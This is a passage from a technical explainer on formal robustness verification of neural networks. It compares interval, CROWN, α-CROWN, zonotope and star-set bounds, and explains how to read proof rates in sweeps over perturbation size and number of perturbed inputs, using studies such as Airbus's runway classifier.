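| 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00, unknown | 1.00, unknown | 0.625, unknown |

The entry 0.542 is (0.5625 + 0.25)/1.5, and 0.625 is (1 + 0.25)/2. At k = 3, a tighter method proves a property that looser methods leave unknown, as happened with ACAS Xu at 8% uncertainty. At k = 4, the property is still true but none of the three methods proves it, although splitting the problem into cases would.

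The same formulas give the largest magnitude that each method can prove when all four inputs change. Intervals and plain CROWN need r to be at most 0.6, so ε can be at most 0.6/4 = 0.15. α-CROWN needs (r² + 0.25)/(2r) to be at most 0.6, which rearranges to

r² − 1.2r + 0.25 ≤ 0

The larger root is 0.6 + √0.11, or about 0.932, so ε can be at most about 0.233. Optimising the slopes raises the largest provable magnitude by 55%, although the network is stable at every magnitude.

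### Why optimised slopes can beat an exact solver

Before α-CROWN, verifiers that needed tight bounds usually used linear programming, which finds the largest or smallest value of a linear formula under linear constraints. A linear program can use the upper line and both lower lines of every undecided neuron, which together form a triangle around the ReLU. It finds the best bound these triangles allow, but it is slow and hard to run efficiently on graphics processors (GPUs).

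If both methods start from the same limits l and u, the best possible slopes give exactly the same output bound as the linear program, though α-CROWN's search may stop short of them. Xu and colleagues show that α-CROWN can still find a tighter bound than the linear program. The linear program has to treat l and u as fixed numbers, whereas in α-CROWN the limits on later layers depend on the slopes in earlier ones. Adjusting a slope can therefore tighten l and u in later layers, which shrinks the triangles there. In the case they plot, α-CROWN's bound starts well below the linear program's and quickly rises above it. They report that α-CROWN takes one or two orders of magnitude less time than solving the linear program.

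The four-input network has only one hidden layer, and the limits on that layer are already exact. α-CROWN has no earlier limits to improve, so it can only match the linear program here.

An α-CROWN result also depends on how many rounds the search ran. Running more rounds may prove stability at a point that was unknown before, so an evaluator comparing two runs needs to know whether they used the same number.

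### Zonotopes and star sets

Some verifiers carry a whole set forwards through the network instead of substituting backwards. A zonotope describes each value as a centre plus multiples of shared noise terms, where each noise term ranges from −1 to 1. In the example, input i is 0.125 + 0.25e_i, and s is 0.5 + 0.25(e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + e₄). If two neurons both contain e₁, the verifier can track how they vary together. Weighted sums are exact because the verifier only has to add up the multiples.

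DeepZ, by Singh, Gehr and colleagues, in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, handles an undecided ReLU by placing it between two parallel lines of slope u/(u − l). The ReLU's output becomes

u/(u − l) · z + μ + μe_new, with μ = −ul/(2(u − l))

where e_new is a fresh noise term for the error. Write e for the average of the four original noise terms, so that s = 0.5 + e when r = 1. Then h₁ becomes 0.5625 + 0.75e + 0.1875e₅, and h₂ becomes 0.0625 + 0.25e + 0.1875e₆. Subtracting them gives

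f = 0.5 + 0.5e + 0.1875e₅ − 0.1875e₆

The deviation is therefore at most 0.5 + 0.1875 + 0.1875 = 0.875. This is tighter than plain CROWN's bound of 1 but still too loose for a proof. At k = 3 the zonotope's bound is 0.708, which is also above the tolerance.

In their experiments, the DeepPoly team found DeepPoly more precise than DeepZ, the opposite of the result here. Zhang and colleagues compared CROWN with Fast-Lin, an earlier method that uses the same parallel lines as DeepZ. On a seven-layer image classifier with 1,024 neurons per layer, CROWN raised the average provable magnitude by 26%, from 0.00134 to 0.00169. So CROWN's slope rule helps on average, and the four-input network is an exception built to expose its weakness. An evaluator can't assume that the method with the better average will give the tighter bound at a particular point.

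A star set also has a centre and a list of directions, but its multipliers must satisfy linear constraints, which can be more complicated than a range from −1 to 1. Pal, Manzanas Lopez and Johnson (2023), in *Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis*, use star sets in the tool NNV to check regression networks that estimate a battery's charge and a turbine engine's remaining useful life. In one example, a table holds four sensor readings over four time steps, and a single entry may change by up to 2. The star set for this table needs only one direction because only one entry can change.

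A weighted-sum layer multiplies the centre and each direction by the weights, which is exact. At an undecided ReLU, the constraints can include all three sides of the triangle, and the verifier can then find the output's limits by linear programming. On the four-input network, the highest value of f that the triangles allow is at s = 1, where the upper line of h₁ is (r + 0.5)²/(2r) and h₂ can be 0. This upper limit on f is the same as α-CROWN's, so a star set with these constraints would also prove k = 3 and leave k = 4 unknown.

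### Cost, supported layers and current practice

Zhang and colleagues estimate that backward substitution takes on the order of m²n³ operations for a network with m layers of n neurons. Doubling the width therefore multiplies the work by about eight, and doubling the depth multiplies it by about four because each layer requires its own substitution back to the inputs. The same team still bounded a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. α-CROWN repeats this kind of calculation in every round of its search and relies on a GPU to keep the time down.

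| Method | Bound at k = 3 | Main cost | Non-linear functions covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.75 | about two runs of the network | any increasing function |
| Plain CROWN, DeepPoly | 0.75 | a walk back to the inputs for every layer | ReLU, tanh, sigmoid; also arctan in CROWN and max pooling in DeepPoly |
| α-CROWN | 0.542 | repeated bound calculations, usually on a GPU | ReLU in the original tests; extends to others |
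| Zonotopes (DeepZ) | 0.708 | one forward pass with a growing list of noise terms | ReLU, tanh, sigmoid |
| Star sets with triangles | 0.542 | linear programs | ReLU in this example |

Tanh and sigmoid are curved, so the verifier needs different lines for them. It uses tangents and lines between two points on the curve, chosen so that the whole curve stays between them. This added about 20% to the computing time in the CROWN experiments. DeepPoly is less precise for max pooling, which keeps the largest value in a group. Unless one value is certain to be the largest, DeepPoly uses a constant as the upper limit, so that limit no longer depends on the inputs.

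Early tools needed a new derivation for each network architecture. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020) automated this derivation in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* for networks with branches and shortcuts, including image networks such as DenseNet and the transformers used for language. Their software, auto_LiRPA, follows the network's graph backwards from the output and adds up the coefficients where several paths lead back to the same neuron. It still needs a linear relaxation for every operation in the graph, so an unusual operation can prevent a proof even when the rest of the network is simple.

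Some methods fall between intervals and full linear bounds. Kaulen and colleagues describe CROWN-IBP, which uses intervals for the hidden layers and linear bounds only for the output. DeepPoly can stop its substitution at an intermediate layer and use the numerical limits there. Both approaches are faster than full linear bounds but usually give looser results. Two evaluators who both report using linear bounds on the same network could get different numbers of proofs if one used intervals to find l and u.

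Current tools share no default method for computing bounds. De Palma and colleagues treat intervals, CROWN or DeepPoly, and α-CROWN as interchangeable choices. Their software runs on an implementation of α-β-CROWN, which combines optimised slopes with case splitting. *FAME*, which comes partly from Airbus, uses plain CROWN, and NNV offers star sets. Linear bounds are thus common in recent work, but a tool described as using "CROWN" may or may not optimise the slopes. In the four-input example, that setting alone determines whether k = 3 is proved or unknown.

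Each method is sound, so a proof from any of them is enough. It therefore makes sense to run a fast method on every test point and use α-CROWN only on the points left unknown. With ε = 0.25, intervals would settle k = 1 and k = 2 with very little computation, leaving only k = 3 and k = 4 for α-CROWN.

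## Proof rate as the perturbation grows

The proof rate is the share of tested points at which a verifier proves the property. It generally falls as the perturbation magnitude ε grows, for two reasons. Larger perturbations push the network's output past the allowed limits at more points, making the property false there. The verifier's bounds also get looser, so it fails to prove the property at some points where it is still true. The first problem requires a better network and the second a better verifier, but the proof rate alone doesn't distinguish between them.

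### How one neuron's relaxation loosens

Suppose a ReLU's incoming value has centre c and half-width r, so its limits are l = c − r and u = c + r. As long as r is at most |c|, the verifier's formula for the neuron is exact. Once r exceeds |c|, the neuron is undecided, and the upper line of its relaxation is −ul/(u − l) above the ReLU at zero. Substituting the two limits gives

largest gap = (r + c)(r − c)/(2r) = (r² − c²)/(2r)

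The region between the upper line and the ReLU is a triangle with horizontal width 2r and this gap as its vertical thickness at zero. Its area is therefore

½ × 2r × (r² − c²)/(2r) = (r² − c²)/2

For a neuron with c = 1 or c = −1, the error grows as follows:

| Half-width r | Largest gap | Area |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.417 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.333 | 4 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 7.5 |

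Doubling r from 2 to 4 makes the gap 2.5 times as large and the area five times as large. The gap grows by about 1 per unit of r just after the neuron becomes undecided, and its growth then slows towards ½ per unit. CROWN keeps only one lower line, which adds a second triangle of area (r − |c|)²/2 and brings the total area between its two lines to r(r − |c|).

In the first hidden layer, r is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the neuron's weights. With 784 inputs and weights averaging 0.02 in absolute value, that sum is about 15.7, so a neuron with centre c = 1 becomes undecided at an ε of about 0.064. Neurons with different centres and weights become undecided at different values of ε, so raising ε adds new undecided neurons and increases the error from those already undecided.

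### How the errors build up with depth

In later layers, the computed half-width includes errors from earlier layers. For example, a second-layer neuron with centre 1 and a true half-width of 0.8 never switches off in the perturbation set, so it needs no relaxation. But if errors from the first layer widen its computed half-width to 1.2, the verifier has to treat it as undecided, which adds a gap of (1.44 − 1)/2.4 = 0.183.

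Weights can also enlarge an error as it passes through a layer. If a neuron adds up 20 earlier outputs, each with a weight of 0.5 and an upper limit that is 0.1 too high, its own upper limit can be 1 too high. Substituting back to the inputs removes some of this looseness, but each upper line still contributes its gap at zero as a constant, and these constants don't cancel because they all push the output's limits outwards. If every layer multiplied the error it received by 1.5, ten layers would multiply it by about 58, before counting the new error that each layer adds.

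A deep network can therefore lose most of its proofs over a small increase in ε, even if its actual behaviour hardly changes.

### Running a sweep

A magnitude sweep repeats the same verification task at a series of magnitudes:

1. Fix the test points, the form of the property, the output tolerances, the verifier's settings and the time limit. If any of these changes partway through, the proof rate may move for reasons unrelated to ε.
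2. Choose magnitudes that run from nearly all points proved to nearly none, and include the disturbance expected in service. A coarse pass shows where the answers change, and a finer pass can then concentrate on that region.
3. At each magnitude, run an attack, which is a search for counterexamples.
4. Run the verifier on the points where the attack found nothing.
5. Plot the shares of points proved, violated, unknown and timed out, stacked so that they add up to 100%.

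Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification*, used 20 magnitudes between 0.001 and 0.4 for the coarse pass. They then moved up from the largest proved magnitude and down from the smallest violated one, in steps of 0.002, until the verifier timed out in each direction. Attacking first saves time because a counterexample makes a proof attempt pointless. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial, describes that tool as also attacking before it attempts a proof. The tool's usual attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts from many inputs, changes each one in small steps that reduce the margin, and moves an input back whenever it leaves the perturbation set.

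### Separating instability from loose bounds

The true share of stable points is at least the proved share and at most 100% minus the violated share. The gap between these bounds is the share of points that are unknown or timed out, called unresolved below. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) similarly places a classifier's true robust accuracy inside an interval and narrows it with better verification.

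At ε = 0, every correctly classified point is trivially proved. At any larger ε, each point that has lost its proof is either violated or unresolved. Violated points are unstable, while unresolved points may or may not be. So if the violated share rises by as much as the proved share falls, the fall is due to instability in the network. If the violated share barely changes, the verifier is the more likely cause, provided that the attack is strong.

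Running a second verifier on the same points gives more direct evidence, because any difference in proof rate must come from the verifiers. *VNN* (2023) ran ERAN and SafeDeep on the same small digit classifiers at perturbation magnitudes up to 0.1, and the two tools had different proof rates.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) published enough detail in *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* to apply this reasoning. They ran α-β-CROWN on 1,000 images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with a limit of 120 seconds per image. The table shows two of their networks, both trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training, which uses images perturbed to cause errors. The small network has three hidden layers and about 0.17 million parameters, and the large one has six and about 2 million.

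| Network | ε | Proved | Correct under a PGD attack | Neurons not undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.1 | 96.6% | 97.6% | 72.0% |
| Small | 0.2 | 89.5% | 95.7% | 34.8% |
| Small | 0.3 | 29.4% | 93.1% | 6.2% |
| Large | 0.1 | 94.5% | 98.0% | 78.4% |
| Large | 0.2 | 2.3% | 96.1% | 17.2% |
| Large | 0.3 | 0.0% | 92.2% | 0.1% |

Between ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, the large network's proof rate fell by 92.2 percentage points, while its accuracy under attack fell by only 1.9. At ε = 0.2, the share of its points that are truly stable could be anywhere from 2.3% to 96.1%. But on the small network at the same ε, the proofs show that the attack overestimated this share by at most 6.2 points. If the attack is about as reliable on the large network, most of the unproved points are stable and the verifier failed to prove it. At ε = 0.3, every point on the large network that was not violated timed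 out at the 120-second limit. The large network is both deeper and wider than the small one, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of depth.

The results on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, are more mixed. Liu and colleagues used 200 images and a limit of 180 seconds. They required the correct label, so at ε = 0 the proof rate equals the network's accuracy, which was 59.2% for their smallest TRADES network. Its proof rate was 46.5% at ε = 2/255, 22.5% at 4/255, 5.0% at 6/255 and 1.0% at 8/255. At 8/255 it still classified 29.9% of images correctly under attack, so about half of the drop in proof rate from ε = 0 came from confirmed failures of the network and the other half from unresolved cases. This split is approximate because the attack figures must come from a different number of images. Several of them, such as 62.7% for another network, are impossible with 200 images.

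Liu and colleagues tested ordinarily trained networks only on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation of 2/255, because larger perturbations are very hard for current verifiers. The study therefore doesn't show how the proof rate for these networks changes as the perturbation grows.

### The largest proved magnitude at each point

An evaluator can also look for the largest magnitude ε at which the verifier proves each point stable. Every perturbation allowed at one magnitude is also allowed at any larger one, so a proof also holds at all smaller magnitudes, and a counterexample remains valid at all larger ones.

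A verifier can return unknown at one magnitude and prove the property at a larger one. Interval bounds never get tighter when the box grows, but plain CROWN's can, because it sets the slope of a neuron's lower line to 1 when the upper limit is larger in absolute value than the lower limit, and to 0 when it is smaller. Suppose a neuron in a later layer has computed limits of −1.00 and 1.01 at one magnitude, and −1.03 and 1.02 at a slightly larger one. At the smaller magnitude, the slope is 1 and the lower bound on the neuron's output is −1.00. At the larger magnitude, the slope is 0 and the lower bound is 0. If the property requires an output above −0.5, the verifier proves it only at the larger magnitude. Time limits and slope searches that stop early can have the same effect.

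The evaluator can correct for this by counting a point as proved at ε if the verifier proved it at ε or any larger magnitude. The correction is sound and can only raise the proof rate.

If the verifier's answers change from proved to not proved only once as the magnitude grows, binary search can find the largest provable magnitude among 200 candidates in about eight queries. It tests the middle magnitude, discards the half that the answer settles, and repeats. An unknown or a timeout settles neither half. Treating it as "not proved" still gives a sound result, but the search may miss a larger magnitude that the verifier could have proved.

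Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, reduced these delays by testing two magnitudes at once and cancelling either query if the other's answer made it unnecessary. On 12 digit classifiers, this cut the average elapsed time per image from 9,781 to 6,717 seconds. The method averaged 11.8 queries per image, compared with 12.7 for ordinary binary search.

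The largest proved magnitude depends on both the network and the verifier. *DualApp* (2022) treats it as a measure of the network's robustness and of the verification method's precision. In the four-input example, changing the method from intervals to α-CROWN raised the largest proved magnitude from 0.15 to 0.233. The evaluator can also record the smallest magnitude at which an attack succeeds, and the true limit lies between that and the largest proved magnitude.

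Verifiers have most trouble when ε is close to the true limit, the smallest perturbation that can change the network's label, because the margin left to prove is small. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) computed this limit exactly for 31 problems and set ε below it, in some cases at 99.9% of the limit, so every problem was robust. With 600 seconds per problem, five leading verifiers gave the correct answer on only 19 to 27 of them. Some failures were wrong answers rather than timeouts. At 99.9% of the limit, several verifiers reported violations that do not exist, which Troxell and colleagues attribute mainly to numerical tolerances. A reported violation near the limit therefore needs checking on the network itself.

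Results from one magnitude can also speed up work at another. Bounds computed for one ε remain valid at any smaller ε, though they may be looser than necessary, but some may no longer hold at a larger ε. Bosman, Liu and colleagues restarted a general-purpose solver from its saved search at the nearest solved magnitude. Starting from proved cases, it solved 170 queries that had previously exceeded a one-hour limit. They did not test this in a leading verifier, and their solver lacked the specialised bounding methods those tools use, so the gains in practice may be smaller.

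### Airbus's runway classifier

*Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2024) used the ordering of answers to run fewer queries on an industrial prototype. The network classifies 32 by 32 greyscale images taken from a taxiing aircraft as an aircraft, a vehicle, a person or none of these. It has about 8,000 ReLUs and classified 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly. Airbus does not plan to use this version in a product.

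The team varied the magnitudes of noise and brightness change together. Noise lets every pixel change independently by up to ε, while a brightness change shifts all pixels by the same amount, up to β. Five values of ε and six of β give 30 combinations per image. If the network is robust at one combination, it is also robust when either magnitude is smaller, so the boundary between proved and violated on a grid of the combinations is a staircase.

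The algorithm traces the boundary between proved and failed combinations, starting with the highest noise level and the smallest brightness change. If the verifier finds a counterexample, every larger brightness change at that noise level also fails, so the algorithm moves to the next lower noise level. If the verifier finds a proof, every lower noise level at that brightness change is also proved, so the algorithm moves to the next larger brightness change. For m noise levels and m brightness changes, the number of queries is proportional to m instead of m². After a timeout, the algorithm marks the combination as unknown and runs a binary search over the remaining noise levels, which can take more queries.

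Elboher and colleagues used Marabou, a complete verifier, with a limit of 22,500 seconds per query and 80 hours per image. It ran 13,231 queries, and the algorithm deduced the other 59% of the answers. The analysis finished for 1,097 images. With no brightness change, the results were:

| Noise ε | Proved | Violated | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,097 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 235 | 325 | 537 |
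| 0.1 | 14 | 829 | 254 |
| 0.15 | 4 | 1,036 | 57 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 1,087 | 8 |

At ε = 0.05, the verifier could no longer prove stability for 862 images, but only 325 of them (38%) had a known counterexample. At ε = 0.1, 829 of the 1,083 images without proofs (77%) had one. The low proof rate at 0.1 is therefore mostly due to actual instability in the network, while at 0.05 the cause is unknown for most of the images. The unresolved share peaks at an intermediate magnitude because counterexamples become easier to find as the perturbation set grows. The table also leaves out 48 correctly classified images that ran past the 80-hour limit. These were probably hard cases, so the true unresolved share is likely somewhat higher.

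Between 0.05 and 0.1, 221 images lost their proofs and the number of violations rose by 504. The new violations could all be images that were unresolved before, so an evaluator needs the results for each image, not just the totals, to see whether those 221 became violated or unresolved.

The results for contrast are much clearer. A contrast change scales each pixel's distance from an average brightness by a factor between 1 − γ and 1 + γ. As γ rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the number of images proved stable fell from 1,103 to 241 out of 1,145. At most three were unresolved at any value, so nearly all of this fall is real instability. For brightness changes without noise, the verifier resolved every image and still proved 958 of 1,097 stable at β = 0.5. It probably could resolve these cases because contrast and brightness each depend on a single number, whereas noise varies 1,024 pixels independently.

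Elboher and colleagues conclude that the classifier is considerably more vulnerable to noise than to brightness or contrast. Part of this difference follows from the definitions, because noise of up to ε includes every brightness shift of up to ε. The size of the difference is still informative, since at a magnitude of 0.1 noise produced 829 violations and brightness only 24.

### Distributions of critical magnitudes

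The critical magnitude of an input is the largest ε at which the network still gives the correct label throughout the neighbourhood. An evaluator who knew this value for every test point could compute the true stable share at any ε as the share of points with a critical magnitude of at least ε. Plotting the true stable share against ε shows how critical magnitudes are distributed.

Bosman, Berger and colleagues estimated these distributions for 12 ordinarily trained, fully connected digit classifiers, using up to 100 training images and 100 test images for each. They tested perturbation magnitudes (ε) from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002, allowing an hour per query. The best network depended on the magnitude. On training images at ε = 0.012, a network named *net* was robust on 100% of the images it classified correctly, and *relu_4_1024* on 93%. At ε = 0.04, the figures were 49% for *net*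 and 66% for *relu_4_1024*. An evaluator who compared them at only one of these magnitudes could pick the wrong network for the disturbance expected in use.

For 11 of the 12 networks, a statistical test did not reject a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve. The test also found no significant difference between training and test images. Bosman, Berger and colleagues suggest that evaluators could use such a distribution to predict robustness on new images without verifying many of them. That is plausible for typical images, but the images that fail under very small perturbations matter most for safety, and a sample of about 100 contains few of them. Most of their adversarially trained networks did not fit a log-normal distribution, so the pattern is not general.

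Inputs that are fragile on one network are not always fragile on another. Between pairs of networks, the rank correlation of critical magnitudes averaged 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images, where 1 means identical rankings. Evaluators should therefore repeat the sweep after replacing a network, even if they keep the same test points.

The distributions were much less precise for networks that were harder to verify. For an ordinarily trained convolutional network on MNIST, 76% of test images had a timeout or memory failure between the largest proved magnitude and the smallest violated one. The average gap between those magnitudes was 0.012, or six steps of the search. For an adversarially trained version, the figures were 98% and 0.037. Adversarial training generally raised the critical magnitudes but made them harder to measure, so reporting only the largest proved magnitudes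 may understate its benefit.

### Steep curves and training seeds

Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, ran a sweep on ordinarily trained networks. They trained ten copies of a small MNIST image classifier, changing only the random seed, which determines the random choices made during training. They then ran α-β-CROWN on 100 test images per network, with a limit of five minutes per image. The standard deviation measures how much the ten proof rates differed.

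| ε | Average proof rate | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |

The ten networks had almost the same accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.057 points. Their proof rates differed widely, partly because the curve is steep. The average proof rate falls by about 30 points for each 0.001 increase in ε, so two networks with the same curve shifted by 0.001 in ε would differ by about 30 points at a fixed ε. Comparing the ε at which each network reaches a 50% proof rate would show how far apart the curves are.

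Le and Cao repeated the experiment with networks that classified images of the surface of Mars by whether they contained frost. The average proof rate fell more gradually relative to ε, from 77.3% at 0.0003 to 39.1% at 0.0009, and the standard deviation across seeds ranged from 4.9 to 11.8 points. The magnitudes in these experiments are not directly comparable with those of Liu and colleagues, who used the original MNIST pixels, because Le and Cao normalised their images before training. Within either experiment, a difference of a few points between two networks at one magnitude is weak evidence that one training method is better, since changing the seed could produce a difference of the same size.

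## Proof rate as more inputs are perturbed

The magnitude sweeps raised ε for a fixed set of perturbed inputs. An evaluator can also hold ε fixed and raise k, the number of inputs that may change at once. A network may tolerate a 5% error in one sensor but not in sixteen, and the verifier's bounds also loosen as more inputs vary.

### Worst cases add up, but random errors partly cancel

In the magnitude sweep, the half-width of a first-layer neuron's weighted sum was ε times the total of the weights' absolute values. Inputs that stay fixed add nothing to it, so if w_i is the weight on input i, the half-width is

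r = ε × (the sum of |w_i| over the perturbed inputs)

If the weights all equal w, r = kεw, so doubling k widens the first layer's limits as much as doubling ε. The relaxation error grows with r as it did in the magnitude sweep.

Real weights differ, so the half-width grows only roughly in proportion to k. With weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, the worst sets of one, two, three and four inputs give half-widths of 0.5ε, 0.8ε, 0.9ε and 1.0ε. For a fixed set, the half-width depends on which inputs it contains as well as how many.

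Random noise behaves differently. Suppose each input moves independently by an amount drawn evenly from −ε to ε. Each movement has a variance of ε²/3, and the variances of independent movements add up, so with equal weights the standard deviation of the sum is

εw√(k/3)

This grows only as the square root of k, because some inputs move up while others move down. The worst case is √(3k) standard deviations away from the original value:

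| Perturbed inputs k | Worst case, in units of εw | Standard deviation, in units of εw | Worst case ÷ standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.58 | 1.7 |
| 16 | 16 | 2.3 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.8 | 17 |
| 784 | 784 | 16 | 48 |

Suppose a neuron has 784 weights, all equal to 0.02, and its sum is 1 before any perturbation. At ε = 0.1, lowering every input by 0.1 reduces the sum by 1.57 and switches the neuron off. Under random noise, the standard deviation of the sum is only 0.032. Ten thousand random samples would rarely move the sum by more than about 0.13, so the neuron would stay on in all of them. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on sums of independent random numbers, shows that the chance of a given sample switching it off is below 1 in 10^69.

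If this sum were the network's output and the tolerance were 1, sampling would find no failures even though the property is false. An attack would find the failure immediately, since it moves every input in the harmful direction instead of at random. The largest deviation seen in sampling is a lower limit on the true worst case, and the verifier's bound is an upper limit. The gap between them tends to widen as k grows.

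Whether the worst case matters in practice depends on what causes the errors. Independent electronic noise in 784 pixels will almost never push one neuron's value in the same direction at every pixel. Errors with a common cause can do this, for example when several sensors drift as the equipment warms up, and an attacker can do it deliberately. For an evaluator who cares only about independent noise, a statistical estimate may be more useful than a proof over the whole box.

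### Choosing the inputs for a sweep over k

If each new set of perturbed inputs includes all the inputs in the last one, a proof for one set also holds for the smaller sets, and a counterexample also holds for the larger ones, just as with perturbation magnitudes. The true share of stable points then can't rise as k, the number of perturbed inputs, increases. If the evaluator instead draws a new random set at each k, these guarantees no longer hold, and the share may rise because the new set happens to contain less influential inputs.

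The curve also depends on the order in which inputs are added. The proof rate drops earlier when the most influential inputs are added first than when the least influential are. A proof rate "at k = 8" therefore needs a list of the eight inputs, or a statement that it covers every possible set of eight.

### The aircraft-bearing study

The ForMuLA project, by EASA and Collins Aerospace, checked the stability, robustness and monotonicity of a network whose bearing-life estimates maintenance staff would use on the ground. Cofer also lists an assessment of how well the methods scale. EASA's summary gives no proof rates. According to the summary, the demonstrations produced concrete evidence on these properties, but the tools need further development to handle networks with many inputs.

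*Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* combines an approximate verifier with a second step, a search for counterexamples by simulation, to settle more cases and handle larger problems. The second step matters more as k grows, because the verifier leaves more points unknown. But simulations that choose perturbations at random also become less likely to come near the worst case.

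Kirov and Rollini (2024), in *Benchmark*, released the trained networks, test data and example properties so that others could test their verifiers on them. The problems became part of VNN-COMP, an annual competition that runs verifiers on a common set of tasks. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022) describes robustness properties that perturb 2 to 16 inputs by 5% to 40%. The 2026 competition still used these ranges, on three convolutional networks (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

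Difficulty varies widely across these ranges. Going from perturbing two inputs by 5% to perturbing sixteen by 40% multiplies both the magnitude and the number of perturbed inputs by eight. If the inputs and their weights have similar sizes, the first layer's half-widths grow about 64-fold.

Under the same assumption, perturbing 16 inputs by 5%, eight by 10%, four by 20% or two by 40% gives roughly the same half-width in the first layer. If the proof rates at these four settings differ widely, either a few inputs dominate or the later layers respond differently to large and small changes. Detecting this requires varying both the number of inputs and the size of the perturbation.

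With only 16 perturbed inputs, it is also practical to check every combination of their extreme values. The box has 2^16 = 65,536 corners, and running a small network on all of them usually takes little compute. This can find counterexamples that random sampling misses, but it can't prove stability.

### One sensor or all, one time step or all

Sensor data recorded over time raises a further question, namely whether an error affects one reading or persists. Pal and colleagues define four kinds of noise for such data:

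- one feature at one time step
- one feature at every time step
- all features at one time step
- all features at every time step

A feature here is one kind of measurement, such as a battery's voltage. Their battery network estimates charge from five features over 30 time steps, so the four kinds of noise perturb 1, 30, 5 and 150 inputs. They set the noise as a percentage of the feature's mean, required the estimate to stay within 5% of the true charge, and tested 100 consecutive time steps.

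| Battery noise | Perturbed inputs | Proof rate at 1% noise | Proof rate at 2.5% noise | Average time at 2.5% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature, one step | 1 | 100% | 100% | 0.7 s |
| One feature, all steps | 30 | 100% | 100% | 21.0 s |
| All features, one step | 5 | 100% | 0% | 0.8 s |
| All features, all steps | 150 | 100% | 0% | 59.1 s |

The number of perturbed inputs is a poor guide to the proof rate. The verifier proved stability with 30 perturbed readings of a single feature, even at 10% noise, but proved nothing at 2.5% noise on five readings from different features. Perturbing all 150 readings instead of those five changed neither the proof rate nor the paper's score for partial overlap with the permitted range, but made the calculation about 70 times slower. Pal and colleagues suggest that noise at the final time step affects the output most. In the half-width formula,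 the earlier readings add to k but have little weight.

They chose the single feature at random, so its perfect score doesn't show how the other four would do. Testing each feature separately could show which one causes the drop. This would take about four more queries per time step, each under a second for noise at one step.

Pal and colleagues describe the network as non-robust at the higher noise levels, where the proof rate falls from 100% to 0%, but their method doesn't search for counterexamples, so the answer at these points is unknown. With five perturbed inputs there are only 32 corners to try, so an evaluator could quickly check whether some of the failures are real. The sudden drop is less surprising because the 100 test points are consecutive and so tend to have similar inputs and margins. This also makes them weaker evidence than 100 points from different drives.

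The second network estimates the remaining life of a turbine engine from 17 features over 30 time steps. Its permitted range was 10 units either side of the true remaining life. The paper's text gives the three noise levels as 0.1%, 0.5% and 1%, but its results table lists 1%, 2.5% and 5%. Perturbing either one reading or all 17 features at one step gave a proof rate of 13% at every noise level. Perturbing one feature at all 30 steps gave 13%, 12% and 8% respectively.

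The proof rate stays at 13% whatever the noise, which suggests that something other than noise caused most of the failures. Pal and colleagues say the network follows the true remaining life poorly, so many of its predictions were probably outside the permitted range before any perturbation. Centring the range on the network's own prediction would have separated instability from inaccuracy. Pal and colleagues left out the case with all 510 inputs perturbed because it took too much computation, and argued that noise on every sensor for a long period is unlikely in industry.

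### Covering every set of k pixels

When any k inputs may change, the number of possible sets of k inputs grows much faster than k. One can estimate the time needed to check each set separately for a 28 by 28 image from the speed of an existing verifier. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) reports that an approximate verifier took 4,925 seconds for 750,000 queries, or about 6.6 milliseconds each, on an ordinarily trained digit classifier with seven layers of 200 neurons.

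| k | Sets of k pixels | Time for one image |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 306,936 | 34 minutes |
| 3 | 80,007,984 | 6.1 days |
| 4 | 15,621,558,876 | 3.3 years |

Few-pixel verifiers avoid most of this work by proving stability for larger sets of pixels. For k = 3, a simple way to do this is to group pixels by the image's 28 rows. Any three pixels lie in at most three rows, so the verifier can check every choice of three rows, letting all 84 of their pixels change. These 3,276 checks cover all 80 million sets of three pixels and would take about 22 seconds at 6.6 milliseconds each.

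These larger sets are much harder to verify. If the pixels have similar weights, letting 84 of them change instead of three makes the first layer's half-widths 28 times as large. Some proofs will therefore fail, and the verifier has to subdivide those sets. It can split the 84 pixels into four blocks of 21 and leave out each block in turn, which gives four sets of 63 pixels. Any three pixels lie in at most three of the blocks, so at least one of the four sets contains them all. Proving all four sets therefore covers every choice of three pixels from the original 84.

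A counterexample for a large set disproves the property only if it changes at most k pixels. If k is three and the counterexample changes 40 pixels, the verifier has to subdivide the set, just as it would after an unknown answer.

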